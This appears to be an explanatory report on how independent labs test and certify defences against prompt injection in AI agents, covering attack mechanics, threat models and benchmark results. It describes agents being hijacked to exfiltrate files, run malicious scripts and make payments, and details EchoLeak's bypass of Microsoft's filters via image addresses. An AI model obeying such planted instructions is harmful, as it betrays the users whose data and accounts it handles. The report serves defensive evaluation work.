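# Independent testing and certification of defences against prompt injection in AI agents

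## What prompt injection is and why buyers want outside tests

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions where the model will read them, and the model acts on them. In the indirect form, the attacker, without logging in to the system, places the instructions in an email, web page or shared file that the model reads on a user's behalf. The term dates from 2022. The problem became more pressing with AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them send mail, run code or buy things. An injected instruction can make an agent take harmful actions as well as give bad answers. Many companies now sell protection against prompt injection, but buyers mostly have to rely on the seller's claim that it works.

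### One inbox, step by step

Suppose an office worker has an agent that can read her mail, search her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise the morning's inbox. One message is from a stranger and, below the pleasantries, says that whoever handles the mailbox should forward three files to an outside address. The files are old canteen menus, which a tester would choose deliberately so that forwarding them does no harm.

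The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the worker's request. The model responds with a call to open the inbox. The software carries out the call and adds the text of all twelve messages to the end of the prompt. The model could plausibly write a summary next, but it could also call a search for the menus, because the prompt now contains a request for them and developers train these models to meet requests. If the model makes that call, the software runs it with the worker's permissions, then runs the next one, which sends the files. The model then writes an accurate summary of the worker's morning, and she has no reason to suspect anything unless she looks in her sent folder.

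The stranger needed neither a password nor a conventional software bug. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes experiments that work the same way. CAISI gave an agent a legitimate task in a simulated workplace and planted hostile instructions in data the agent would read while doing it. One of the planted tasks was to send all of the user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, and CAISI could often get the agent to carry out tasks of this kind. The model dates from October 2024, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current products, but the test design is still relevant.

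### Why the database cure does not carry over

Database programmers met a similar problem in the 1990s. In SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a web form, the website inserts it into a command, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with blanks in it and pass the visitor's text separately as values for the blanks. The database interprets the command without using those values, so nothing a visitor types can become part of it.

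*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why nobody can do the same for a language model. The model receives one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), with no separate blanks for data, and predicts the next token. The developer's rules, the worker's request and the stranger's email all enter that sequence. David C accepts that adding labels to mark the email as data makes an attack harder. But the labels are tokens too, and nothing outside the model forces it to treat the email as data.

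He suggests comparing a language model instead to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into using them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so the realistic aim is to make attacks less likely to succeed and less damaging when they do.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

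The attacker sends an employee one email, padded with headings on many office topics so that Copilot is likely to retrieve it. When the employee later asks an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The email contains instructions for the model to find the most sensitive item in its context and write that item into the web address of an image. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the secret to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

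Microsoft had several defences, and the researchers bypassed all of them. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, so they phrased the email as if for a human colleague and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed links in a less common format. The web page accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request. The researchers could also stop Copilot from citing the email as a source by writing that compliance rules forbade mentioning it.

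Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May, and both went public on 11 June, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft said that no customer had suffered from it, so EchoLeak is a demonstration against a live product, not a known theft. More uncomfortably for buyers, Ravia knows of no setting that a customer could have changed to prevent it. He recommends a guardrail from Aim, a defence outside the model that inspects its inputs and outputs, but gives no measurements of how well it works.

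### What attackers are doing so far

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases and validated the matches, largely by hand. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed four-fifths of these. Across the wider collection, the aims included keeping AI crawlers off content, exposing bots and improving reputations. When the team tested 13 models on such pages, the highest rate of compliance was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

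Google scanned several editions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that it had found mostly pranks, search-ranking tricks and crude experiments. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise may start from a very small number.

Both teams searched public pages for familiar wording. Neither search would have found the EchoLeak email, which avoided such wording and was sent privately. The studies therefore give a minimum count of clumsy attempts and very little information about careful ones.

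Security vendors have also reported individual incidents. Zscaler found live websites with hidden instructions for AI agents to pay a small cryptocurrency fee. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, four of the 26 models that Zscaler tested in a sealed environment made the payment, though the attacker's wallet showed no payments of the amount requested. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file was disguised as engineering guidelines and instructed coding agents to install malicious software. In the firm's tests, OpenAI's Codex complied in more than 90% of attempts. However, this case involves a single file on one computer, and Forever Security sells the software that detected it.

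The incident with the clearest consequences happened at Cline, which makes a coding agent. In December 2025 the company set an agent to sort the problem reports that anyone can file on its public project page, and let it run commands. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), a researcher reported the danger on 1 January, but the company reacted only when he published it on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February somebody used the credential that was still active to release an altered version of Cline's software, which also installed a harmless program that users had not asked for. The altered version was downloaded about 4,000 times before the company withdrew it, according to a vendor's blog cited in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). *Post-mortem* shows how an injected instruction could have exposed the credential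 but never states that one did, and the AI Incident Database is also cautious in the title of its entry, *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026).

Real attempts are mostly crude and the known damage is small, but planning only for crude attacks would be a mistake. OpenAI's post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters practise on people. Its example is a 2025 email written as if by a colleague following up on a meeting. The email lists some dull tasks, tells the reader's AI assistant that it has full authorisation, and asks it to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. In testing, this worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user made one particular request. A filter could identify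 such a message as hostile only with evidence that the meeting never took place or that the compliance system belongs to an outsider. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### Three families of defence

Developers *train the model* by exposing it to many injected instructions and rewarding it when it ignores them and finishes the user's task. Vendors *filter content* by placing a separate program, often a smaller model, between the agent and outside material to block anything that looks like an injected instruction. Engineers *restrict the agent's actions* with fixed rules in ordinary software, which still apply if the model follows an injected instruction.

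In the inbox case, training should lead the model to summarise the stranger's request without acting on it. A filter should remove the message before the model reads it. A rule might block attachments from leaving the company until the worker confirms. But the trained model may still obey the request, the filter may remove mail the worker needs, and the rule will interrupt her whenever she sends a client an attachment. Attackers can also get around rules. According to an essay from O'Reilly, researchers extracted customer data from Salesforce's agent platform in 2025 even though it sent data only to trusted domains. The registration of one trusted domain had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars.

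Many products combine these methods. OpenAI reports that training defeats most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT, and that a second mechanism blocks the remaining transmissions or asks the user to confirm them, but its post includes no rates for either. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that nobody can solve the problem once and move on. Buyers who accept this still have to choose between products that all claim to reduce the risk.

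### Why use does not reveal quality

Most software faults show up in ordinary use. An owner notices within a day if an agent botches summaries or a filter keeps deleting harmless mail, but security weaknesses show only under attack. Let *p* be the share of attacks that get past a defence and *n* the number of attacks in a year. If the attacks are independent, the chance of a year without a successful one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With no attacks, that chance is 100% for every product, including one that does nothing. With two attacks, customers have a 96% chance of a year without a successful attack if the defence stops 98% of attacks, and a 25% chance if it stops only half, so plenty of the weaker product's customers will still be satisfied.

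Even this assumes that the customer notices a successful attack. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen at most a broken image. A guardrail's logs are also a poor guide, because they omit the attacks it missed and may include harmless text it blocked. When Google ran a naive search of the web for injected instructions, it mostly found teaching material about prompt injection. According to the O'Reilly essay, days without incident also create false confidence, which leads people to connect their agents to more and more sensitive systems.

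The seller can attack its own product and publish the score, but a large number of attacks may include only a handful of different ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained copies of one small model on the output of two automated attack tools. One tool had produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tried new attacks on 40 tasks that they had chosen as weak spots. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of them, and the other copy on 11. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a trick tends to reword it thousands of times. Forty tasks is a small sample, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

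All this weakens the incentive to build good defences. A seller who spends heavily on security cannot easily charge for it if buyers can't tell its product from a cheaper one. A large bank might hire its own attackers to test a product, but a small firm cannot, and if a thousand customers each test the same product, they waste a great deal of effort. Buyers are therefore interested in outside testers whose results many of them can use.

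Sales material often confuses four terms for this outside work. In a *test*, somebody runs attacks against a specific version of a product with specific settings and records the results, good or bad. In an *audit*, somebody checks whether an organisation follows the procedures it claims or is required to follow, for instance whether it sells the same version that it sent to the laboratory. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement that the product met stated requirements, normally based on tests, audits or both. *Accreditation* is a higher body's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that an accredited laboratory tested its guardrail even if the guardrail failed the test.

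Laboratories, auditors and public institutes already do some of this work for AI agents. Whether a buyer should rely on it depends on what is measured, who measures it and how the testing body is set up. What to measure has to be decided first, because nobody can judge whether a tester is competent without knowing what the test covers and what kind of attacker it assumes.

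## Deciding what is tested and against which attacker

Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos 5 model as a browsing agent and found that attacks succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios. No attacks succeeded when the company's strongest safeguards were switched on. Both results appear in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document that accompanies that model. They differ because they describe different targets of evaluation. A target of evaluation is the exact versioned combination of model, defence, tools, permissions and settings that a test covers. A buyer needs to know which combination was tested to interpret a result.

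### Four possible targets

A tester can attack the *bare model*, giving it ordinary tools but no added defence. A buyer can take a good result as evidence that this version of the model is a sensible starting point for the kind of work tested, but the result reveals little about other work. In Anthropic's coding test, attackers succeeded at similar rates against Mythos 5 (0.45% of attempts) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.31%). In the browser test, they succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, about thirty times the 0.93% rate against Sonnet 5.

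The result also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and assembles its prompts. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took attacks that had succeeded in a simple research harness and replayed them in two commercial coding agents with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 replays succeeded. Some of the failed attacks would probably have failed on a second run in the original harness too, since the study replayed only earlier successes, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Changing the harness can also change which type of input an agent is most vulnerable to. In *ClawSafety* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was most vulnerable to attacks through skill files (instruction files that extend an agent) in one harness and through email in another.

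Outside testers may not have access to a model without its safeguards. When Anthropic compared its models with competitors' on a shared benchmark, it tested its own without safeguards but tested the others through public services that "may or may not include additional safeguards".

Testing the *guardrail alone* is cheaper. With no agent involved, the tester feeds it harmless and hostile text and counts what it flags. A good result means that the guardrail recognises those attacks in text of that format, at a known rate of false positives. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors, allowing each to flag 1% of harmless items. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in a public benchmark that had supplied some of its training material, but only 2.1% in another benchmark, which consisted of the output of an agent's tools. At its default setting,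 PIGuard also flagged the message "Password updated." and would have stopped 59.8% of the second benchmark's tasks with no attacker present. A detector from Horizon-Labs, trained on agent-style text, caught 82.2% of the injections in the second benchmark with almost no false positives. A guardrail-only test is therefore useful if the text comes from the sort of agent the buyer runs.

It still leaves out what happens after the guardrail flags something. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the PromptGuard detector blocked one attack slightly better than a specially trained model, but the agent behind it finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks because the detector discarded whole documents that the agent needed. More formal assessments have the same gap. Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* covers a November 2026 announcement that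 NCC Group had examined 72 security claims about version 26.2 of a gateway that controls agents' permissions. Buyers learn about that version of the gateway but have to find out separately how their own agent behaves behind it.

A test of the *agent with its defence* covers the product as a customer would use it. A good result means this combination, with these settings, withstood the attackers in the test, and a buyer can compare the product with a rival that faced the same attackers. The result may not hold for other settings. Anthropic's result of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios applies to "auto mode", which inspects incoming text and also blocks dangerous actions. Its Claude Cowork product always inspects incoming text, but customers can run it without auto mode, and the system card gives no browser result for that setting. Results also depend on the version of the defence. In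 an earlier post, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded in 13.8% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards, 10.7% with the old safeguards and 2.0% with improved ones.

Testers who report that no attacks succeeded should also explain why. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence that structurally constrains an agent's actions, using 30 hostile cases on each of two models. No attack reached its goal with either model, although the models still complied with some of the injected instructions. The protection came from outside the model, so it still worked when the model was changed, whereas a score of zero that depends on the model ignoring injected instructions may not hold for a different model.

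The last option is *one customer's deployment*, meaning the product as a particular company has installed it, with its own accounts, data and connected services. The result applies most directly to that company. But another company that connects the same agent to its payment system can conclude very little from it, because its deployment is a different target. Testing every deployment separately also repeats the work that shared testing was meant to avoid duplicating.

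### The same guardrail beside two agents

Suppose a guardrail stops 95 of 100 hostile emails, and the model obeys two of the five that get through. Both tell the agent to forward company files to a stranger. One customer's agent can only read the mailbox and display a plain-text summary, so the model tries to forward the files but has no tool to do it. If the test counts a failure when files leave the company, this agent passes with no failures in 100.

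Another customer's agent has the same model and guardrail, but it also has a tool for sending mail. The same two emails now get the agent to send out the company's files, so it fails the test. The guardrail's score is unchanged because it misses five emails in both cases.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, makes the general point in its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The brief says that an injection with limited impact on a tightly restricted agent could lead to data theft if an agent has broad access to files and stored credentials. It also recommends considering the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The read-only agent above cannot communicate externally.

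The choice of tasks can mislead a tester in a similar way. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on an undefended agent in AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated applications. The attacks succeeded in 58.3% of cases in a messaging application and 19.0% in banking, but never in the office application. In one office run the team examined, the model read an instruction to forward a security code but only answered the user's question about her appointments. The model was small and the team used only eight user tasks per application. Still, a guardrail tested only on office tasks like these would get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed without it.

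"Read-only" also needs a careful definition. EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft's assistant through the web address of an image, without any tool for sending mail. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that manage computer networks. When a rule blocked the tool for changing the network's configuration, the agent still made the unsafe choice in every case that involved reading sensitive information, as it had without the rule.

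### The threat model, field by field

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, can write to and can spend.

Liu distinguishes injections by the attacker's goal, which may be to make the agent take a harmful action, perform an unrelated task or distort its answer to the user's own question. A defence can work well against one kind and badly against another. In Liu's tests, injections with unrelated tasks got past every detector that had not been trained for them. The essay *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* recommends starting from the outcomes an organisation wants to prevent instead of from attack wordings, since attackers can always reword.

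Researchers commonly assume, as in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), that the attacker can replace what selected tools return with any text but cannot change the user's request, the developer's instructions, the model or the software that runs it. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) objects that letting an attacker change anything in the environment "overstates the attacker's capabilities", and allows attacks only through realistic points of entry. Liu did this in a simulated shop by placing attacks only in product names, which a marketplace seller would write. Similarly, a stranger can write the subject and body of an email but cannot edit the company's address book.

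An attacker may know the defence, the user's task or the inner workings of the model, and may know one without the others. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tell their automated attacker exactly what the user has asked for, but not which defences are present. The attacker in *PIPETTE* (2026) knows the agent's design and its defence. If a report states only that the attacker had "no inside access", readers can't tell exactly what the attacker knew.

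In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% when the attacker was allowed the most queries. Either figure would be misleading without the number of queries allowed.

Tests differ in how much the attacker sees of the outcome. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, gives its attacker no feedback. Damianakis and Psounis tell their attacker after each attempt whether it worked, what the agent did and what it replied. Someone who emails a stranger's agent sees much less than that. They know the attack worked if the stolen files arrive, but if nothing arrives, the guardrail may have blocked the message, the model may have ignored it, or nobody may have opened the mailbox yet.

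### Should the attacker know the defence?

Security engineers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) traces this principle to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military codes in 1883, and justifies it on the grounds that a test result should reflect the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the attacker. The assumption is also realistic for commercial products, because an attacker can often buy the same guardrail, practise on a private copy and watch every failure. Certification makes this easier, since a useful certificate has to name the defence and its version.

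One objection to testing against such a strong attacker is that it overstates everyday risk. Anthropic calls its own threat model "deliberately permissive", because the attacker can optimise against the exact test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are targeting, and each failed attempt makes detection more likely. *AttriGuard* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the defence, the user's task and the agent's responses, but calls this a stress test and says such an attacker is unlikely in practice. Damianakis and Psounis also warn that their figures do not estimate risk in the wild, where most known attempts are crude.

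The reply is right that a 30% success rate under these conditions does not imply that 30% of hostile emails will succeed. But it is a much stronger argument against some of the assumptions than against others. An attacker can easily learn about a commercial defence, but would find it hard to learn what a particular worker will ask her agent on a given morning, or to make thousands of attempts on her mailbox unnoticed. A certification test could reasonably assume that the attacker knows the defence, restrict the places the attacker can write to, and report results for several limits on the number of attempts. If it reported results only for the highest limit and every product failed, the results would also not help buyers choose between products.

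### Who controls what, and who should hold the certificate

The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a shared responsibility, with each party answerable for the layers it controls. Model developers should train models to resist injection and help others build safeguards. Deployers, who put agents into service, should restrict permissions, isolate the agent from other systems, monitor it and, where appropriate, keep logs. Users decide how much access to grant. Its brief also lists third parties, such as shops whose sites an agent visits, and providers of tools and harnesses.

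The brief has no separate entry for guardrail vendors or agent builders, though both matter a great deal to certification. Guardrail vendors fit best among the tool providers, which the brief defines but assigns no duties. Agent builders, who combine a model, harness, tools and defences into a product, could count as either developers or harness providers. One company can also fill several roles. Anthropic supplies the model, harness and safeguards in Claude Cowork, while a small software firm might buy everything except the harness.

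The Forum does not discuss certificates, but its division by control suggests that the party able to keep the tested combination unchanged should hold the certificate. A model developer can hold a certificate for a version of a model, but cannot promise anything about the tools that others connect to it. A guardrail vendor can hold one for detection and false positives on stated kinds of text. It should not advertise this as proof that a customer's agent is safe.

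The builder is the natural holder of a certificate for the agent with its defence, because it chooses the parts and the default settings. It will need contracts requiring the model developer and guardrail vendor to give notice of changes, because either could alter the product without the builder doing anything. The deployer has to keep to the certified settings or obtain its own certificate for a different configuration. Making deployers responsible for everything would be unfair in cases like EchoLeak, where Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have changed.

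### A scope statement for an invented email agent

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims report task performance and attack outcomes together with the versions of the model and harness, the permissions, the computing budget and the exact trust boundary. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* adds approval steps, network access and how the application displays output, on the grounds that naming the model does not describe the test environment.

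The following statement applies this advice to Postroom, an invented product that could be the agent in the office worker's inbox. Its builder buys in a model, Heron, and a guardrail, Sieve, which are also invented.

| Item | Scope of the Postroom test |
|---|---|
| Target | The agent with its defence, as the builder ships it |
| Versions | Postroom 3.1, including its harness and standing instructions; Heron 2, snapshot of 3 August 2026; Sieve 5.2, rules of 1 September 2026 |
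| Tools | Search and read mail; search and read files; read the calendar; write drafts; send mail with attachments. No web browsing, code execution or deletion |
| Permissions | One employee's mailbox, calendar and files; no administrator rights; may send to any address |
| Settings | Factory defaults: Sieve withholds any item it flags; confirmation before sending is off; memory between sessions is off; the display loads outside images |
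| Legitimate work | Summarise mail, find files, answer questions about the calendar, and send replies and files that the user requests |
| Untrusted channels | Sender names, subjects, bodies and text attachments of outside mail, including mail that a colleague forwards; outside calendar invitations; shared files that outsiders can edit |
| Attacker's knowledge | Knows all three products and their versions, and can practise on a purchased copy; knows the general kind of task but not the user's exact words; has no access to Heron's internal workings |
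| Attempts and feedback | Up to 100 attempts per scenario, with results reported after 1, 10 and 100; sees the agent's actions and replies, and whether Sieve flagged the item |
| Forbidden outcomes | Mail or file content reaches anyone the user did not choose, by message, link or image address; the agent sends a message that the user did not request |
| Exclusions | Misleading summaries; text that the user pastes in; instructions hidden in pictures or sound; hijacked colleagues' accounts; dishonest users; conventional break-ins to the builder's servers; any other version or setting |

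The attacker's goal is to bring about any of the forbidden outcomes. In the test, the old canteen menus stand in for sensitive files.

The exclusion of misleading summaries is the most debatable. Software can check where a file went, but somebody has to judge whether a summary misleads, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that rules on actions don't prevent this kind of harm. Yet if a worker pays a false invoice because her agent called it routine, the attack has succeeded, and a certificate with this scope would not cover it. Excluding pasted text also leaves a gap, since many defences trust whatever the user enters, and an attacker may persuade the user to paste something malicious. A builder that knew its defence handled attachments poorly would have a reason to exclude those as well. The tester should therefore have the final say over the exclusions and publish them with the result.

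## Building the attacks for a test

Postroom's scope statement sets where the attacker can write and how many attempts it gets, but the tester still needs hostile emails. The tester can take them from an existing list, have a program write them or pay people to write them, and this choice can determine the result. In one set of experiments described below, the PIGuard detector stopped every attack from a standard list, but a program that revised its attacks got past the same detector and model in 71% of scenarios.

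### Fixed sets

A static attack set is the cheapest option. The tester inserts each payload where a stranger could have written it, gives the agent a legitimate task and counts how often the agent follows the payload's instructions.

*AgentDojo* (2024), from researchers at ETH Zurich, is the best-known example. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which combines a user's task with an attacker's. The agent works in a simulated office suite, bank, travel service or Slack workspace, and the payloads are placed in ordinary content such as the body of an email. After each run, a short program checks the simulated accounts to see what the agent did, such as transferring money or sending an email, so nobody has to interpret the agent's answer.

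According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can do each malicious task when the user openly asks for it. Other testers should copy this check, because if the agent can't do the task even then, its failure to do it for an attacker isn't evidence that the defence works.

Testing with a fixed set of attacks requires a few hundred runs and no specialist attackers. It is also the easiest kind of test to repeat because every product faces the same text, although a model may respond differently on another day. The set does need maintenance. CAISI spent several days repairing faults in AgentDojo's scenarios and adding attacks it lacked, such as getting the agent to run a program from an untrusted address or send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

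The main weakness is that tests vary the wording of attacks too little. The paper that introduced *AgentDojo* described the benchmark's attacks as relatively simple, and later studies mostly reuse one of its templates and fill in different goals. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that fixed payloads of this kind no longer worked on new frontier models by mid-2025.

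That made the set useless for comparing defences. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the standard template against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, and it succeeded in 0.3% of cases. A guardrail that did nothing would therefore have scored almost perfectly with that model. A defence can also learn the template. PIGuard reduced the template's success rate to 0.0% on every model the team tried, including models that often obeyed it when undefended, but the same team then showed that this result proved little.

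### Writing attacks for one target

In January 2025, CAISI published an early measurement of how much more effective attacks are when tailored to a model. The agent it tested ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version had. Attackers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on the rest, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it.

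The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack settings without being adapted to them. The experiment shows that a model can become more resistant to existing attacks and still be highly vulnerable to an attacker who spends time developing new ones.

CAISI also ran each attack 25 times instead of once on five malicious tasks, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% without any change to the attacks' wording. Success rates differed greatly between tasks. For example, the agent often complied with instructions to download and run a malicious script, but was much less likely to complete a long sequence of stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

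### Automated attackers

An automated attacker writes payloads in a loop, without a human author. It proposes a payload, the tester runs the defended agent on it, and a scoring program grades the result. The attacker then writes new versions of the most promising payloads until one succeeds or it reaches its budget.

Most recent versions use a language model to write the attacks. Some researchers instead calculate which changes of wording would push the target model towards the desired output. This requires access to the model's internal values, and *The Attacker Moves Second* found the approach unreliable. Others train the attacking model itself, rewarding it whenever an attack works. This method requires only the outcome of each attack, but the trained attackers tend to produce little variety.

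The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, used these methods to attack twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against users misusing a model. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had reported success rates near zero. The team chose the method that looked most likely to beat each defence, and its attack success rate was above 90% against most of them.

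For eight of the defences, the team ran a search program on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. One language model suggested eight new payloads at a time, and another graded how close each came to succeeding, from 1 to 10. The team tested seven of these defences on two models, while the eighth was itself a specially trained model. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded.

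| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
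| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, every defence scores the same as no defence against the fixed template. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON both score perfectly against the template, but their scores differ considerably against the search program's attacks.

The undefended row also qualifies the headline result. Spotlighting reduced the search program's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but did almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Protect AI appears to have made GPT-5 Mini worse, but the team left some tasks out of that detector's count, so its figure and the undefended one cover slightly different scenarios. A tester who reported only the rate with the defence on would miss these effects.

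Attacks also succeeded more often when they were built with knowledge of the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent calls the same tools in both runs. Against MELON on the Llama 3.3 70B model, the search program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without a description of how MELON worked and in 95% with one.

Automated attackers may exploit flaws in the scoring program instead of defeating the defence. In one of the team's experiments, the attacker raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. This exploited a general tendency of language models and revealed nothing about the defence under test. The team therefore checked its successful attacks by hand, and a certification laboratory would have to do the same.

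### What a small budget finds

Eight hundred attempts per scenario is a lot, and the search program also had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider normally would not have. Ma and colleagues built an attacker that uses far fewer attempts and much less information. In each round, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier payloads, guesses the type of defence and writes one new payload. The tester plants that payload in front of several different user requests, because a real attacker would not know what the user would ask. The attacker receives only the number of those cases that succeeded, and it stops after six rounds.

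The team tested ten defences and five models. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed template to 28.0%. It rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against a filter called DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. Some defences that restrict an agent's actions held up much better, and they need tests of their own.

Attackers succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 71% in the table for a related model. The two figures are not directly comparable because the attackers had different budgets and feedback. One also needed a payload that worked across many requests, while the other could fit each payload to a single scenario.

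The choice of attack program affects the result even when every program gets the same number of runs. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier automated attackers equal runs on GPT-4o-mini, and the best of them beat PIGuard in 18.1% of cases. A laboratory that had picked that program in good faith would have rated PIGuard noticeably safer than one that used the new attacker. However, the new attacker did worse than the fixed template against some weak defences, because the team required every new payload to differ from its starting payloads. An adaptive attacker therefore does not replace the simple attacks.

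The user's requests in a test need to be written as carefully as the attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, the attacker beat PIGuard in 17.3% of cases where the user had spelled out exactly what to do, and in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to follow whatever some document said. In the second kind of case, the payload can pass as another task in the document and doesn't have to look like an instruction to an AI. A test of Postroom should therefore include open-ended requests, such as "do whatever Maria asks for in her email", as well as precise ones.

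Automated attacks take more resources than a fixed set, mainly because they need more agent runs. With the 80 scenarios and 800 attempts at each, testing one defence on one model can take up to 64,000 runs, although the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 attempts. Automated attacks are also harder to repeat, because the same program writes different payloads each time and its success varies a good deal between runs. Ma and colleagues published their program, but many other research teams withhold theirs for fear of misuse, so another laboratory can't check those teams' results on a newer model.

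### Human attackers

In a human round, the tester recruits people, gives them a web page where they can write payloads and see the agent's response, and pays for successful attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports a round with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search program had also attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

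That comparison is a little unfair because the program had one run per scenario, against as many as several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the program beat the other two. So the program was roughly as good as a skilled individual, and its weakness was that it was only one attacker.

Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions, has done this on a larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which the company added participants' attacks directly to its benchmarks and leaderboards. For a later contest, it worked with the UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models over three weeks, and that 8,648 succeeded.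 The $40,000 prize fund came to less than five dollars per successful attack, excluding staff and computing costs.

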